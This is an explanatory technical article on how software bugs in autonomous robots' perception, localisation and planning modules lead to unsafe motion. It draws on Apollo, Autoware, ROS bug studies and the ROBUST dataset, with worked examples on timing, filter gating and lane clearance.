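# Software reliability in autonomous robots: how bugs in perception, localisation and planning lead to unsafe behaviour

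## How an autonomous robot's software is organised, and what counts as a bug

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, works out where it is, chooses a movement and carries it out, with no person steering from moment to moment. Warehouse carts, delivery robots, drones, robot arms and self-driving cars can all fit that description. Their software is usually a collection of separate programs, often written by different teams, that pass data to one another many times a second. A robot can therefore go wrong because one program contains a mistake, or because two programs that work correctly on their own do not work together.

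### From sensor reading to motor command

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h on a town street, with a pedestrian at the kerb ahead. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the architecture common to two leading open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. The cycle below follows that description.

Perception takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a list of objects, along with the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. Apollo runs one detector on camera images and another on lidar points, then merges the results, partly to remove false detections. In this cycle the list includes one pedestrian, some distance ahead and to the right.

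Localisation runs alongside perception and estimates the car's position. It finds the best match between each lidar scan and a stored high-definition map, then combines the result with GPS readings. Planning needs this estimate because the sensors measure the pedestrian's position relative to the car, while the lanes and the crossing have fixed positions on the map.

Prediction estimates where each detected object will go next, often with a neural network that assigns probabilities to several possible paths. If the pedestrian's most likely path enters the road, planning has to account for it. Planning uses the predicted paths, the car's position and the map to look for a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. It treats distance from obstacles, distance from the lane centre and smoothness as constraints in an optimisation problem, and passes the solution to control, which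 computes the steering and throttle needed to keep the car on the trajectory. These commands travel over the CAN bus, the car's internal message network, which also carries readings from the chassis back to the software. The sensors then measure again from the car's slightly changed position.

The modules run at different speeds. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* reports that in 2023 its developers observed ten messages a second for detected objects, predictions and planned trajectories, fifty for the position estimate, and thirty-three for control commands. The developers present these as reference values, not requirements, because the rates needed depend on the vehicle and where it drives. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between one list of detected objects and the next, and about 40 centimetres between control commands. According to Autoware's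 *Task scheduling*, many of the planning, control and localisation programs also run on a fixed timer and read the newest message at each tick. A planner built this way does not wait for perception, so if the newest message is old, it plans a trajectory for road conditions that have since changed.

A delivery robot on a pavement runs much the same chain at lower speed, but the chain is no longer universal. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps the rule-based pipeline as the default but lets the user select a learned planner at launch. It also allows for "end-to-end" models, which can go from raw sensor data to a trajectory with few or no intermediate steps. One such package in the Autoware project turns six camera images directly into trajectories. The selectable learned planner still gets the car's position, the map, the route, the tracked objects and the traffic lights from the older modules,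 so localisation errors reach it just as they reach a rule-based planner.

### How the programs find each other

Many robots connect their programs with the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is middleware that typically runs on top of Linux. In ROS, each running program is a node. A node that produces data publishes messages on a channel called a topic, and any node that needs the data subscribes to that topic by name. In Autoware, for example, the approved trajectory is published on the topic /planning/trajectory, where the control software reads it. Nodes also read parameters, which are named settings such as a maximum speed or a wheel diameter. A launch file starts a set of nodes together and gives them their names and parameters.

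*ROBUST*, a study of bugs in ROS software (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), explains that the publisher of a topic has no information about its subscribers. A developer can therefore take a lidar driver from one group and a mapping program from another, and connect them by renaming a topic in a launch file, without editing either program.

A drawback is that the connections depend on plain-text names. According to *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey of the current generation of ROS, the middleware links two endpoints when their topic names and data types match. If the names do not match, no link forms, and ROS has no general way to detect that the developer intended one. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose lidar node should publish on /robot0/scan. If the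 node publishes on /robot0/laser_scan instead, the mapping node, still subscribed to /robot0/scan, receives nothing, even though both programs start and run. The same failure occurs if the launch file omits the prefix "robot0" for one node, since the prefix is part of every name that node uses.

Parameters can cause a similar problem. When a node requests a parameter that does not exist, perhaps because its name is misspelt, ROS may supply a default value without warning, and the robot then runs on a value nobody chose for it. ROS 2 adds delivery settings for each connection, such as whether the middleware must resend lost messages. *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) reports that a mismatch between the publisher's and subscriber's settings appears only once communication begins, which is late for a robot with dozens of nodes that is already deployed.

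Components whose names and types match can still make different assumptions about the data. A depth image's type specifies how the numbers are laid out, but not which side of the image is the robot's left. Timperley and colleagues record a driver for the Kinect V2 depth camera that delivered mirrored images to an application written for unmirrored ones. The application processed them as usual. Timperley and colleagues also record a case in MAVROS, the software that links ROS to drone autopilots, where the node published the state of the robot's joints without the time of measurement. The receiving nodes discarded the messages as stale. Discarding stale data is sensible, but these joint readings may have been correct.

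Robots that do not run ROS have this trouble too. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, classified failures from the reports of about 450 dives by Sentry, a deep-sea research robot. In one class of software failure, every component works as expected but the components do not pass each other critical information.

### Bug, software-level failure, system-level failure

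A bug, or fault, is a mistake in code, in configuration, or in the robot's description of itself or its world that can cause a failure. Timperley and colleagues define a failure as an observed inability of the software to perform its function, and a fault as the cause within the software, so that repairing the fault removes the failure. In one bug they report, a subtle error in the file describing an industrial robot arm's joints gave the motion planner an inaccurate model of the arm.

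Failures happen at two levels. A software-level failure is the first thing to go wrong inside a component, such as a crash, a freeze or a wrong value. A system-level failure is a problem that someone observing the whole robot can see.

A bug that Chen and colleagues found in a widely used ROS controller shows the difference. The controller drives robots that steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds, and reports how fast the robot is rotating.

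- **The bug** was an error in the calculation of that rotation.
- **The software-level failure** was a reported rotation in the opposite direction to the real one. Nothing crashed, and the messages kept arriving on time.
- **The system-level failure** depends on the rest of the robot. Suppose a delivery robot has to turn left. It turns left, the controller reports a turn to the right, the software computes a growing error and orders more left turn, and the robot swings past its heading.

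Timperley and colleagues describe another possible result of a node publishing a wrong velocity. Other components may detect and reject the value, and the robot then stops responding. Its owner would report that it had frozen, but the mistake would be in arithmetic several programs upstream.

Deciding whether something is a bug requires judging what the developers intended. When Timperley and colleagues collected their bugs, they checked whether the problem in each doubtful report came from a deliberate design decision or from an omission, a slip or a change in another system. They also counted a problem as a bug if the developers called it one in the discussion. This approach works well for hand-written software, where somebody intended each line to do something and can compare the result with that intention.

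Defining a bug as a mistake in the code works badly for a trained neural network. Training produces the rule a detector uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and that rule is spread over millions of numbers. If the detector misses a pedestrian while its code runs exactly as written, the failure is a learned-model error, and there is no faulty line to repair. A coding bug can look the same to a bystander. For example, if a bug flips the camera image before it reaches the network, the network's output will also be wrong, but a programmer can find the flip and remove it.

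### Malfunction and insufficient performance

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a chip that fails or a program that doesn't meet its specification. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards from systems that have no such faults but still behave dangerously. These hazards come from a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the specification or a limit in technical capability, and which leads to dangerous behaviour only under a particular circumstance, called the "triggering condition". In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The brake is working, but its recognition is not accurate enough for that sign on that road.

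*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a crash in a sensor's firmware mainly under ISO 26262, and spray in the air or dirt on a radar cover under ISO 21448. A sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis.

Software without neural networks can also perform insufficiently or have gaps in its specification. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a badly tuned controller, whose code runs properly but steers poorly. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, uses potholes as an example of a specification gap. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume the specification is safe and look for departures from it. If the specification does not mention potholes,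 a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, and an analysis under ISO 26262 alone will produce no safeguard.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers fix the bugs they find, but Werling and colleagues argue that resolving every identified error, as ISO 26262 requires, does not suit perception. Suppose a detector must find every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Enough testing will always turn up a case that violates this requirement. Engineers can improve the detector, but they cannot reduce its failure rate to zero, so they have to measure the rate and design the system to tolerate it.

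Their worked example, with invented numbers, uses a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of the three detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited number of tests, the estimated chances of a miss are *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

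That is about one encounter in 90,000, from sensors that each miss roughly one in a few hundred to one in a thousand. The formula holds only if the sensors fail independently. A bug in code that all three share, such as one that stamps every reading with the wrong time, would make them all fail at once, and the calculation does not account for this.

Up to Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where the driver must keep watching the road, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can divide the work fairly cleanly. In the lane-keeping system that Werling and colleagues describe, no driver could control a violent jerk of the steering, so a simple limiter developed under ISO 26262 caps the steering force. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so that falls under ISO 21448, with a tolerable rate of perhaps one failure in 1,000 hours. From Level 3 upwards the driver may look away, so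 the gentle drift becomes dangerous too, and the perception software has to be both free of faults and very accurate. Even at lower levels, ISO 26262 ratings can mislead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a component rated as needing only ordinary quality control can still contribute to a hazard covered by ISO 21448.

### Where the line blurs

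Errors in training data are harder to classify. A detector might miss wheelchair users because the people who labelled its training images left those users unmarked. The code in the car contains no mistake, so this is a learned-model error and, in ISO's terms, a functional insufficiency. But the labels are wrong, and correcting them and retraining the network would probably remove the failure, so judged by how it is repaired, it looks a lot like a bug. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because they call for different measures.

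Detection thresholds also make it hard to say what counts as a bug. A detector typically gives each candidate object a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards those below a cut-off set in a configuration file. If an engineer means to set the cut-off at 0.3 but types 0.8, the car will ignore a pedestrian who scores 0.6, which is plainly a bug. If the team instead chose 0.5 after careful tests, the car will ignore a pedestrian in heavy rain who scores 0.4, even though nobody mistyped anything. Lowering the cut-off would catch this pedestrian but also make the car mistakenly brake for more road signs. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of how the team chose the cut-off, which the software itself does not contain.

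ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) responds by extending both older standards to systems that contain AI. It applies an adapted ISO 26262 to AI that malfunctions and an extended ISO 21448 to AI that does not perform well enough. It also adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, with classes of root cause. Other clauses cover designing thresholds and managing datasets from requirements to maintenance, much as engineers already manage code. Werling and colleagues think this shifts safety work from the implementation towards data and tools. They also note that the document starts from error rates already assigned to each AI component, and that for a Level 3 car the existing standards do not explain how to derive those rates from the risk the whole vehicle is allowed to pose.

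## How an error in one module becomes dangerous motion

A software failure becomes dangerous when it changes where the robot goes, how fast it travels or whether it stops. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines danger by the state of the whole vehicle, not by the output of any one module. Under this definition, a car that has to stay in its lane is unsafe when it is at least half a lane width from the lane's centre, which is 1.75 m in a 3.5 m lane. But this treats the car as a point. The edge of a car 1.9 m wide touches the lane line when the car is only (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 m off centre.

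A localisation error uses up the 0.8 m between the car's side and the lane line just as bad steering does, because control acts on the estimated position. Suppose localisation places the car 0.8 m to the left of its true position. Control steers right until the estimated position is at the lane centre. The real car is then 0.8 m right of centre with its side on the line, but the software still reports that it is centred.

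Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated that a passenger car can tolerate a sideways localisation error of 0.57 m on American freeways and 0.29 m on local streets, given lane width, curvature and permitted vehicle sizes. To stay within those limits with the reliability they wanted, the error must be below 0.20 m and 0.10 m respectively 95% of the time. Their risk calculation assumes that every localisation failure leads directly to a planning failure. This is cautious, because later software absorbs many errors, but some errors do affect the car's motion almost that directly.

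### Wrong values, frames and units

Many bugs produce plausible values, which are harder to detect than an impossible one such as a speed of 900 m/s. Timperley and colleagues record a bug in which a mistake in a parameter name made a robot report its position (*x*, *y*, *z*) as (*x*, *x*, *x*). With this bug, a drone 40 m east of its starting point, 3 m north and 12 m up would report the plausible position (40, 40, 40). A planner using that position to bring the drone down to 10 m would order a 30 m descent from a true height of 12 m.

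Positions also depend on a coordinate frame, which is an origin and a set of axis directions. Each sensor measures in its own frame, so the software must convert the readings into a shared one. ROS programs usually count height upwards, while many drone autopilots count it downwards, so without conversion "5 m up" becomes "5 m down". Timperley and colleagues found a related bug in MAVROS, which mishandled rotation when it converted coordinates for the autopilot.

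Small errors in a sensor's coordinate frame can pass a bench test. Suppose a configuration file has a lidar's mounting angle wrong by 2°. An object 5 m away then appears 0.17 m to one side of its true position, which few people would notice. At 40 m the same error shifts the object's apparent position by 1.4 m, far enough that a pedestrian standing in the road can appear to be on the pavement.

The danger of a unit error depends on its direction. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 m to stop. If the planner reads the 13.9 as kilometres per hour, it computes a speed of 3.9 m/s and a stopping distance of 1.2 m, and the car hits the obstacle at almost full speed. The opposite mistake, reading 50 km/h as 50 m/s, gives a stopping distance of 208 m. That car brakes far too early, which could cause a collision from behind, but somebody will notice the error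 on the first drive.

### Late and missing data

Accurate data can be misleading if it arrives late. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its planner is using a list of objects that is 0.2 s old. The car has moved 15 × 0.2 = 3 m since the sensors took their readings, so a stationary object directly ahead is 3 m closer than the list shows.

Full braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m. Suppose the planner leaves no margin and starts to brake when the list puts the obstacle 18.75 m ahead. The real distance is 15.75 m. The speed left at the obstacle is

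*v* = √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15.75) = √36 = 6 m/s

or about 22 km/h. A delay of a fifth of a second has left the car with 40% of its speed, because a braking car covers most of its distance while it is still moving fast and sheds much of its speed in the last few metres. The general rule for a plan with no margin is *v* = √(2 × braking × distance late). At 30 m/s the same delay makes the car 6 m late, and it hits at 8.5 m/s. If the planner had instead aimed to stop 3 m short of the obstacle, the car in the first example would have halted just as it reached it.

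Software can correct for a late measurement if it has the time of measurement. *FusionCore* (Kharwar, 2026) describes a localisation package for ROS 2 that does this. Satellite positions typically reach the package 50 to 200 milliseconds late. It keeps the last second of readings from the inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. When a late position arrives, the package returns to its estimate for the time of measurement, applies the correction there, and replays the stored readings up to the present. Autoware's position filter also compensates for delay, according to ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo*.

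This repair depends on an accurate timestamp. If the timestamp is off by 0.1 s, a car travelling at 15 m/s places a correct measurement 1.5 m from where it belongs, and nothing indicates the error to the filter. Wrong timestamps made NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity lurch during its sixth flight.

When data stops arriving, the outcome depends on how the receiving program responds. It may wait, which is usually safe if the car is stationary. *Txt2Sce* (2025) found that Autoware occasionally failed to start, although a valid path existed, because a long start-up caused the destination to be published after the control modules had begun running. The program may also keep using the last message it received, even as that data becomes outdated. If a warehouse robot's planner crashes just after ordering 1 m/s and the wheels keep obeying that command, the robot will travel 2 m in a 2 s outage.

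A program can also treat missing data as a sign of safety. If a camera driver stops, the detector that depends on it may keep publishing empty lists of objects on schedule. The planner then receives fresh, correctly formatted messages that describe a clear road. A detector that crashed would be less dangerous, because the planner could detect that the messages had stopped. Duplicate processes can also cause data to go missing. Thierauf and Scheutz mention software faults on the underwater robot Sentry in which duplicate processes kept critical sensor data from reaching the navigation system.

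### Wrong but confident

Most localisation software outputs a position together with an estimate of how far off it might be. Reid and colleagues borrow two terms from aviation. The protection level is the software's estimate of its largest possible error, and the alert limit is the largest error that is safe on a given road. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the car is warned and can slow down or stop. If the true error is larger than the protection level, but the protection level is still below the alert limit, there is no warning, and the planning software keeps using a wrong position that is marked as accurate.

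The usual tool for estimating position is the Kalman filter. Between outside measurements it moves its estimate forward using wheel speeds and inertial readings, and it increases a number *P*, the variance of its own error, because those readings drift. When a position fix arrives with variance *R*, the filter blends the fix with its estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. Before blending, many filters apply a gate that throws out fixes too far away to be believable, such as a satellite signal that has bounced off a building. For one coordinate, the gate accepts a fix only if

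(fix − estimate)² / (*P* + *R*) < 9

which means that the fix has to lie within three standard deviations of the estimate. Autoware's filter has a gate of this kind.

Suppose a car's position estimate has drifted 0.8 m sideways during a stretch with no position fixes. A correct fix then arrives with *R* = 0.04 square metres. The filter's *P* should be 0.5 square metres, but a units bug in its noise settings has left it at 0.01.

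| | Correct *P* | *P* with the units bug |
|---|---|---|
| *P* (m²) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Filter's stated standard deviation | 0.71 m | 0.10 m |
| Score, 0.64 / (*P* + *R*) | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Gate | accepts the fix | rejects the fix |
| Error afterwards | 0.06 m | 0.8 m |

With the correct *P*, the filter gives the fix a weight of 0.5 / 0.54, or 93%, and the drift almost disappears. The bug makes the filter discard the only measurement that could have corrected the drift, so the error stays at 0.8 m. That is the full clearance on each side of a 1.9 m car centred in a 3.5 m lane, yet the filter still reports an accuracy of about 10 cm.

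Waiting doesn't help, because the drift grows along with *P*. For the gate to admit a fix 0.8 m away, *P* would have to grow from 0.01 to about 0.031, but at 1.2 m it would have to be 0.12. If the drift comes from a wheel diameter set slightly too large on one side, the estimated heading turns steadily away from the true one, and the sideways error grows with the square of time. The squared error in the formula then grows with the fourth power of time. In a simple filter that adds the same amount to *P* at every step, *P* grows only in proportion to time, so it never becomes large enough for the gate to admit a fix.

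FusionCore's developer described running into this loop on recorded data in a forum post, *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization*. The filter rejected a few poor satellite fixes, its estimate drifted, the next fixes looked worse against the drifted estimate, and it rejected those as well. The developer's remedy was to raise *P* after a run of rejections until the gate accepted fixes again, which cut the error on that recording from 61.4 m to 28.7 m. A rival filter that accepted every fix did better still. ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, uses a time limit. According to its *EKF Failsafe* page, if the satellite position disagrees with the filter's estimate for long enough, usually about seven seconds, the filter resets itself to the satellite position. In seven seconds, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 105 m.

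An understated *R* makes the gate reject measurements in the same way. Kharwar compared FusionCore with robot_localization, the most widely used ROS package for the job, on twelve recordings of a robot driving around a university campus. The satellite data came with a stated standard deviation of 3 m. In one recording, 5% of the fixes were off by more than 46 m. robot_localization's gate used the stated 3 m and rejected so many fixes that the package fell back on counting wheel turns and finished with an average error of 265 m. On a day when 5% of the fixes were off by more than 13 m, its average error was 11.5 m. Kharwar has a clear interest in the comparison, but the second recording is a fair control because the robot, campus and configuration were the same.

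Filters often report the wrong confidence even without an unusual bug. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, tested four filters that combine lidar with inertial readings on 67 recorded tracks from ground vehicles. The reported variances were between 100 and 10 million times too small. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter reported centimetre accuracy while its position estimate was kilometres off. The researchers traced the fault to the lidar update step, which treats the measurements as containing more new information than they do. The reported variance depended mainly on the configuration and hardly at all on how well the measurements fitted, so it gives a planner very little information about whether the vehicle is lost. Autoware's developers say they have no reliable way to determine the variances for its lidar map matching,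 so it outputs preset values.

### How perception faults reach the plan

A detection usually passes through tracking and prediction before it reaches the planner. The tracker links detections across frames, so that a pedestrian detected at 10.0 s and again at 10.1 s becomes one object with a velocity. Prediction then uses that velocity to estimate where the object will be. Each step can reduce an error or make it worse.

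The tracker usually filters out a position error that lasts one frame, but a velocity error causes an error in predicted position that grows with time. If a bug gives a car driving correctly in the next lane a sideways speed of 1 m/s towards the robot's lane, the prediction module places the car 3 m to the side after three seconds, almost in the centre of the robot's lane. The planner then brakes hard, even though the car is staying in its own lane.

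*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deliberate attacks on vehicle sensors, describes the same route. To make a self-driving car brake by faking a vehicle directly in front of it, an attacker has to place the fake very close, and fake objects within 5 m are hard to create against modern lidars. It is easier to fake a moving vehicle at medium range, so that the car's prediction module expects it to enter the car's path. The attacker has to sustain the fake over many frames, which existing spoofing techniques can do. A bug such as a sign error in the velocity code meets that condition without an attacker, because it is present in every frame.

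Losing a track causes the opposite error, making a moving object look still. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 m from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and will reach it in 2 s. The detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, but its label flickers between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and each change makes the tracker drop the old object and create a new one. The new object has no history, so the tracker starts it at zero velocity. The prediction module then predicts that the pedestrian will stay still, and the planner treats the path as clear. A third of a second later, the label changes again and the velocity resets to zero. Repeated label changes also wiped out a tracked object's history before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018.

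To filter out false detections, trackers often wait for several matching ones before they report a new object. At ten frames a second, a three-frame rule delays the report by 0.3 s, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 4.5 m. If the track breaks repeatedly, the delay recurs each time.

Not all of these errors lead to a collision. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a bug in Apollo where the car ahead was almost stationary, but the prediction module gave it a path that would block an overtaking manoeuvre. The planner kept the autonomous car behind it, although there was room to pass. An observer would see a car that doesn't finish its journey, but the cause was in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code.

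### Unsafe plans from correct inputs

A planner can also produce dangerous motion when its inputs are correct. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software, separates planner errors from upstream errors by checking the planned path against the objects that perception and prediction reported, rather than those actually present. The planner is at fault if the path hits a reported object, while a collision with an object that perception missed is an upstream error.

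Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for faults in Apollo's planner in simulation and traced the dangerous behaviour they found to 15 root causes. In one case, Apollo's car hit a stationary vehicle. Perception detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 m, and the car could brake at 6 m/s², which Kim and colleagues calculate would have stopped it in around 6.5 m. Those figures imply a speed of about 8.8 m/s, from which braking at only 2 m/s² would also have stopped the car within 20 m. It crashed because the step that smooths the path, partly for passengers' comfort, prevented hard braking. Perception was partly at fault because it had been unreliable at longer range, but it still detected the vehicle early enough for the planner to stop the car.

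Another Apollo fault came from a distance check in the planner, which allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no further apart than half their combined width plus a 0.3 m buffer. With 3.5 m lanes the limit is 3.8 m. On one road the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the planner ruled out the lane change and the car couldn't reach its turning. The driver got no warning that the lane change was impossible.

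Unsafe motion can also arise when no single module is clearly at fault. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) observes that research on planning and control usually assumes ideal perception. The planner in the timing example above braked at the right point for the data it had, and would have been safe if the data had been 0.2 s fresher. An engineer who tested the planner alone would find no bug, and one who tested perception alone might regard a 0.2 s delay as normal. This is partly why, as *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) concludes, it remains difficult to link a failure of the whole vehicle to one module's output at one moment.

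### Masking, and when it stops working

Many errors never affect the robot's behaviour because a later part of the system compensates for them. Fault-injection experiments can measure how often this happens. The mechanisms are simple, but each works only up to a limit.

Filtering removes errors that are brief or random. In Kharwar's demonstration, a satellite fix 500 m from the true position scored 60,505 against a rejection threshold of 16.27, so the filter discarded it and the estimate was unaffected. Averaging 100 readings cuts random error to a tenth of that in a single reading, but it does not reduce a constant offset, such as the one caused by mounting a sensor 10 cm from the position given in the configuration file. After 100 readings the offset is still 10 cm, but the filter's reported confidence has increased.

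A gate can also fail by being too loose. After a long gap without satellite data, FusionCore relaxes its gate so that it can recover. In one recording the gap lasted 211 seconds, and the first fixes afterwards included a cluster of 105 that were 720 to 840 m from the true position. The relaxed gate accepted them, and the position error reached about 788 m before the filter recovered. Kharwar proposes rejecting any fix that implies a speed above 20 m/s. But 720 m in 211 seconds is only 3.4 m/s, so the check would catch these fixes only if it compared them with the movement recorded by the wheels, not with the time since the last good fix.

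Some filters also adjust their noise settings from the fixes they accept, which creates a feedback loop. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that accepted fixes are always less scattered than fixes in general, because the gate removes the most distant ones. A filter that adjusts to them underestimates the noise, narrows its gate and rejects more good data, even if its model is otherwise perfect. For a single coordinate, the paper's formula gives accepted fixes 97% of the true variance at a threshold of 9 and 77% at a threshold of 4. If the filter retunes repeatedly, its variance estimate settles at about 97% of the true value at a threshold of 9 and 53% at a threshold of 4. A threshold of 9 is therefore fairly safe from this loop alone, and the gate in the earlier example closed only because of the units bug. FusionCore limits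 the loop by never letting its noise estimate fall below the configured value.

**Redundancy** lets one source cover for another, as in the earlier calculation with three sensors and a two-out-of-three vote. It depends on the errors being independent and on the system being able to tell which source is wrong. PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, can run one position filter and switch sensors if data is lost. According to its documentation, this does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending inaccurate data. The alternative is to run several filters on different combinations of sensors and use the one whose data is most consistent.

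Comparing two position estimates can expose overconfidence without knowing the true position. Rønning and colleagues show that if two filters disagree by more than their stated variances allow, at least one is overconfident, provided their errors do not tend to run in opposite directions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are sound, because if both filters use the same wrong map or the same badly calibrated lidar, the shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and they agree on a wrong position.

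A single error can also reach several modules at once. Autoware's *Localization component design* lists planning, control and perception as users of the localisation estimate. A heading error of 1.5°, the limit that Reid and colleagues set for freeways, shifts the mapped position of an object 30 m ahead by about 0.8 m and turns the planned path and the steering by the same angle. Because all three modules share the error, a check that compares them finds nothing wrong.

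Replanning limits how long the robot acts on a bad plan. If a car that replans every 0.1 s brakes at 6 m/s² for a false obstacle that appears in one frame, it loses 0.6 m/s before the next plan, which a passenger might feel as a twitch. If the false obstacle persists for 2 s, the car loses 12 m/s and could be close to a standstill in moving traffic. Replanning also doesn't correct a lasting error in the robot's estimated position, because each new plan starts from the same wrong position and repeats the mistake.

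Replanning can itself cause a failure. Apollo stops at stop signs by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. Kim and colleagues found that if the car computed a new route after its front had crossed the stop line, the planner cleared its history and classified the situation as ordinary lane driving. It never ran the stop-sign routine again, so the wall stayed in place and the brakes stayed on.

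**Physical slack** is the space and time left when something goes wrong. A 0.3 m error in a lane with 0.8 m of clearance does no harm. Slack varies from place to place. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out that a car can safely drift further towards the outermost line of a highway than towards a lane with traffic in it, and that how much further depends on the gaps between the vehicles there. Speed also matters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled perception failures with the same probability in different settings. The failures reduced safety more on open road than at intersections at high speed, but less at low speed.

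Errors that are safe separately can combine to take a car out of its lane. Suppose localisation is out by 0.4 m, control strays 0.3 m from the planned path, and the map puts the lane line 0.2 m from its real position. Each error is within the 0.8 m clearance, so a test of any one of them would pass. If they all point the same way, they add up to 0.9 m and the car crosses the line. In a 3 m lane the clearance falls to 0.55 m, so an error that has been harmless for months can put the car over the line.

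Missions can also tolerate some deviation. Thierauf and Scheutz found that 192 of 445 Sentry dives departed from the plan in some way, yet 421 completed their main objectives. This is a weaker form of tolerance than masking, because the robot's behaviour often did change, and an operator or the robot's own recovery routine saved the dive. An underwater survey can tolerate a wandering track that would take a car out of a 3.5 m lane.

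Slack can also hide a harmful bug. Timperley and colleagues give the example of a robot whose safety controller no longer responds when its bumper touches something. If the robot never hits anything, or another sensor detects the contact, the mission goes as planned. The fault is present on every run, but the robot behaves normally until it first needs the bumper.

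## Bug records from Robot Operating System projects

Users and developers of open-source robot projects report bugs on public issue trackers, others discuss them there, and somebody then commits a code change to fix them. By classifying enough of these records, researchers can see which kinds of bug are common and which make robots move incorrectly.

Several of the bugs described so far come from ROBUST, the collection of 221 bugs that Timperley and colleagues assembled. They chose seven ROS projects that somebody on the team knew well, then searched each one's issue tracker, proposed code changes and commit history. They found 208 bugs in about 1,800 issues.

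| Project | What the software does | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Kobuki | runs a small wheeled base | 57 |
| geometry2 | converts positions between coordinate frames | 42 |
| MAVROS | links ROS to drone autopilots | 40 |
| Universal Robot | drives industrial arms | 25 |
| Motoman | drives industrial arms | 22 |
| TurtleBot | runs a low-cost robot built on the Kobuki base | 11 |
| Care-O-bot | runs a service robot with arms and cameras | 11 |

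The published breakdown omits the other 13. They probably include the bugs the researchers cite from ROS's own communication code and from a confidential source.

Two of the five researchers, picked at random, labelled each bug independently, and all five met to settle disagreements. They later relabelled 30 bugs as a check. The labels matched for 24 of them, and the other six each had one label wrong or missing. The counts for the large classes below are therefore fairly reliable, but the count for a class of seven or eight bugs could easily be off by one or two.

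The team also rebuilt the software as it was when each bug was present. This was laborious because the bugs date from 2010 to 2018, a period with 12 ROS releases, and a typical bug needs versions of between three and a hundred other packages from the same time. Each rebuilt version is stored in a Docker image, a packaged environment that runs the same way on any machine. According to the ROBUST README, an image contains the developers' fix, scripts that switch the code between its buggy and fixed states, and a test for the bug. Anyone can therefore try a new bug-finding tool on both states.

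### Ordinary mistakes, with a robot attached

Timperley and colleagues sorted the causes of the 221 bugs into seven classes. A bug can belong to more than one class, so the counts add up to more than 221.

| Class of fault | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General programming | 123 | a wrong arithmetic operator, or a variable that never gets a starting value |
| Build and deployment | 77 | a package that the software needs but does not list |
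| Evolution | 37 | a library or a motor's firmware changes and the code that uses it does not |
| Run-time configuration | 28 | a wrong parameter value or topic name |
| Concurrency | 20 | two threads use the same data without coordinating |
| Models | 20 | wrong joint limits, or a missing conversion between coordinate frames |
| Systems | 8 | somebody unplugs a USB cable and the driver tries to read from a Bluetooth port instead |

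More than half the bugs involve mistakes that could occur in any program. Only 20 of the 221 are faults in the robot's model of itself and its world, the class closest to robotics. In an earlier talk about the collection, *188 ROS bugs later*, Timperley (2019) attributed roughly one bug in twelve to type errors, such as passing text where a function expects a number.

An ordinary mistake in a motor driver can still make a motor move incorrectly. A fault's class indicates which tools might find it, but is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

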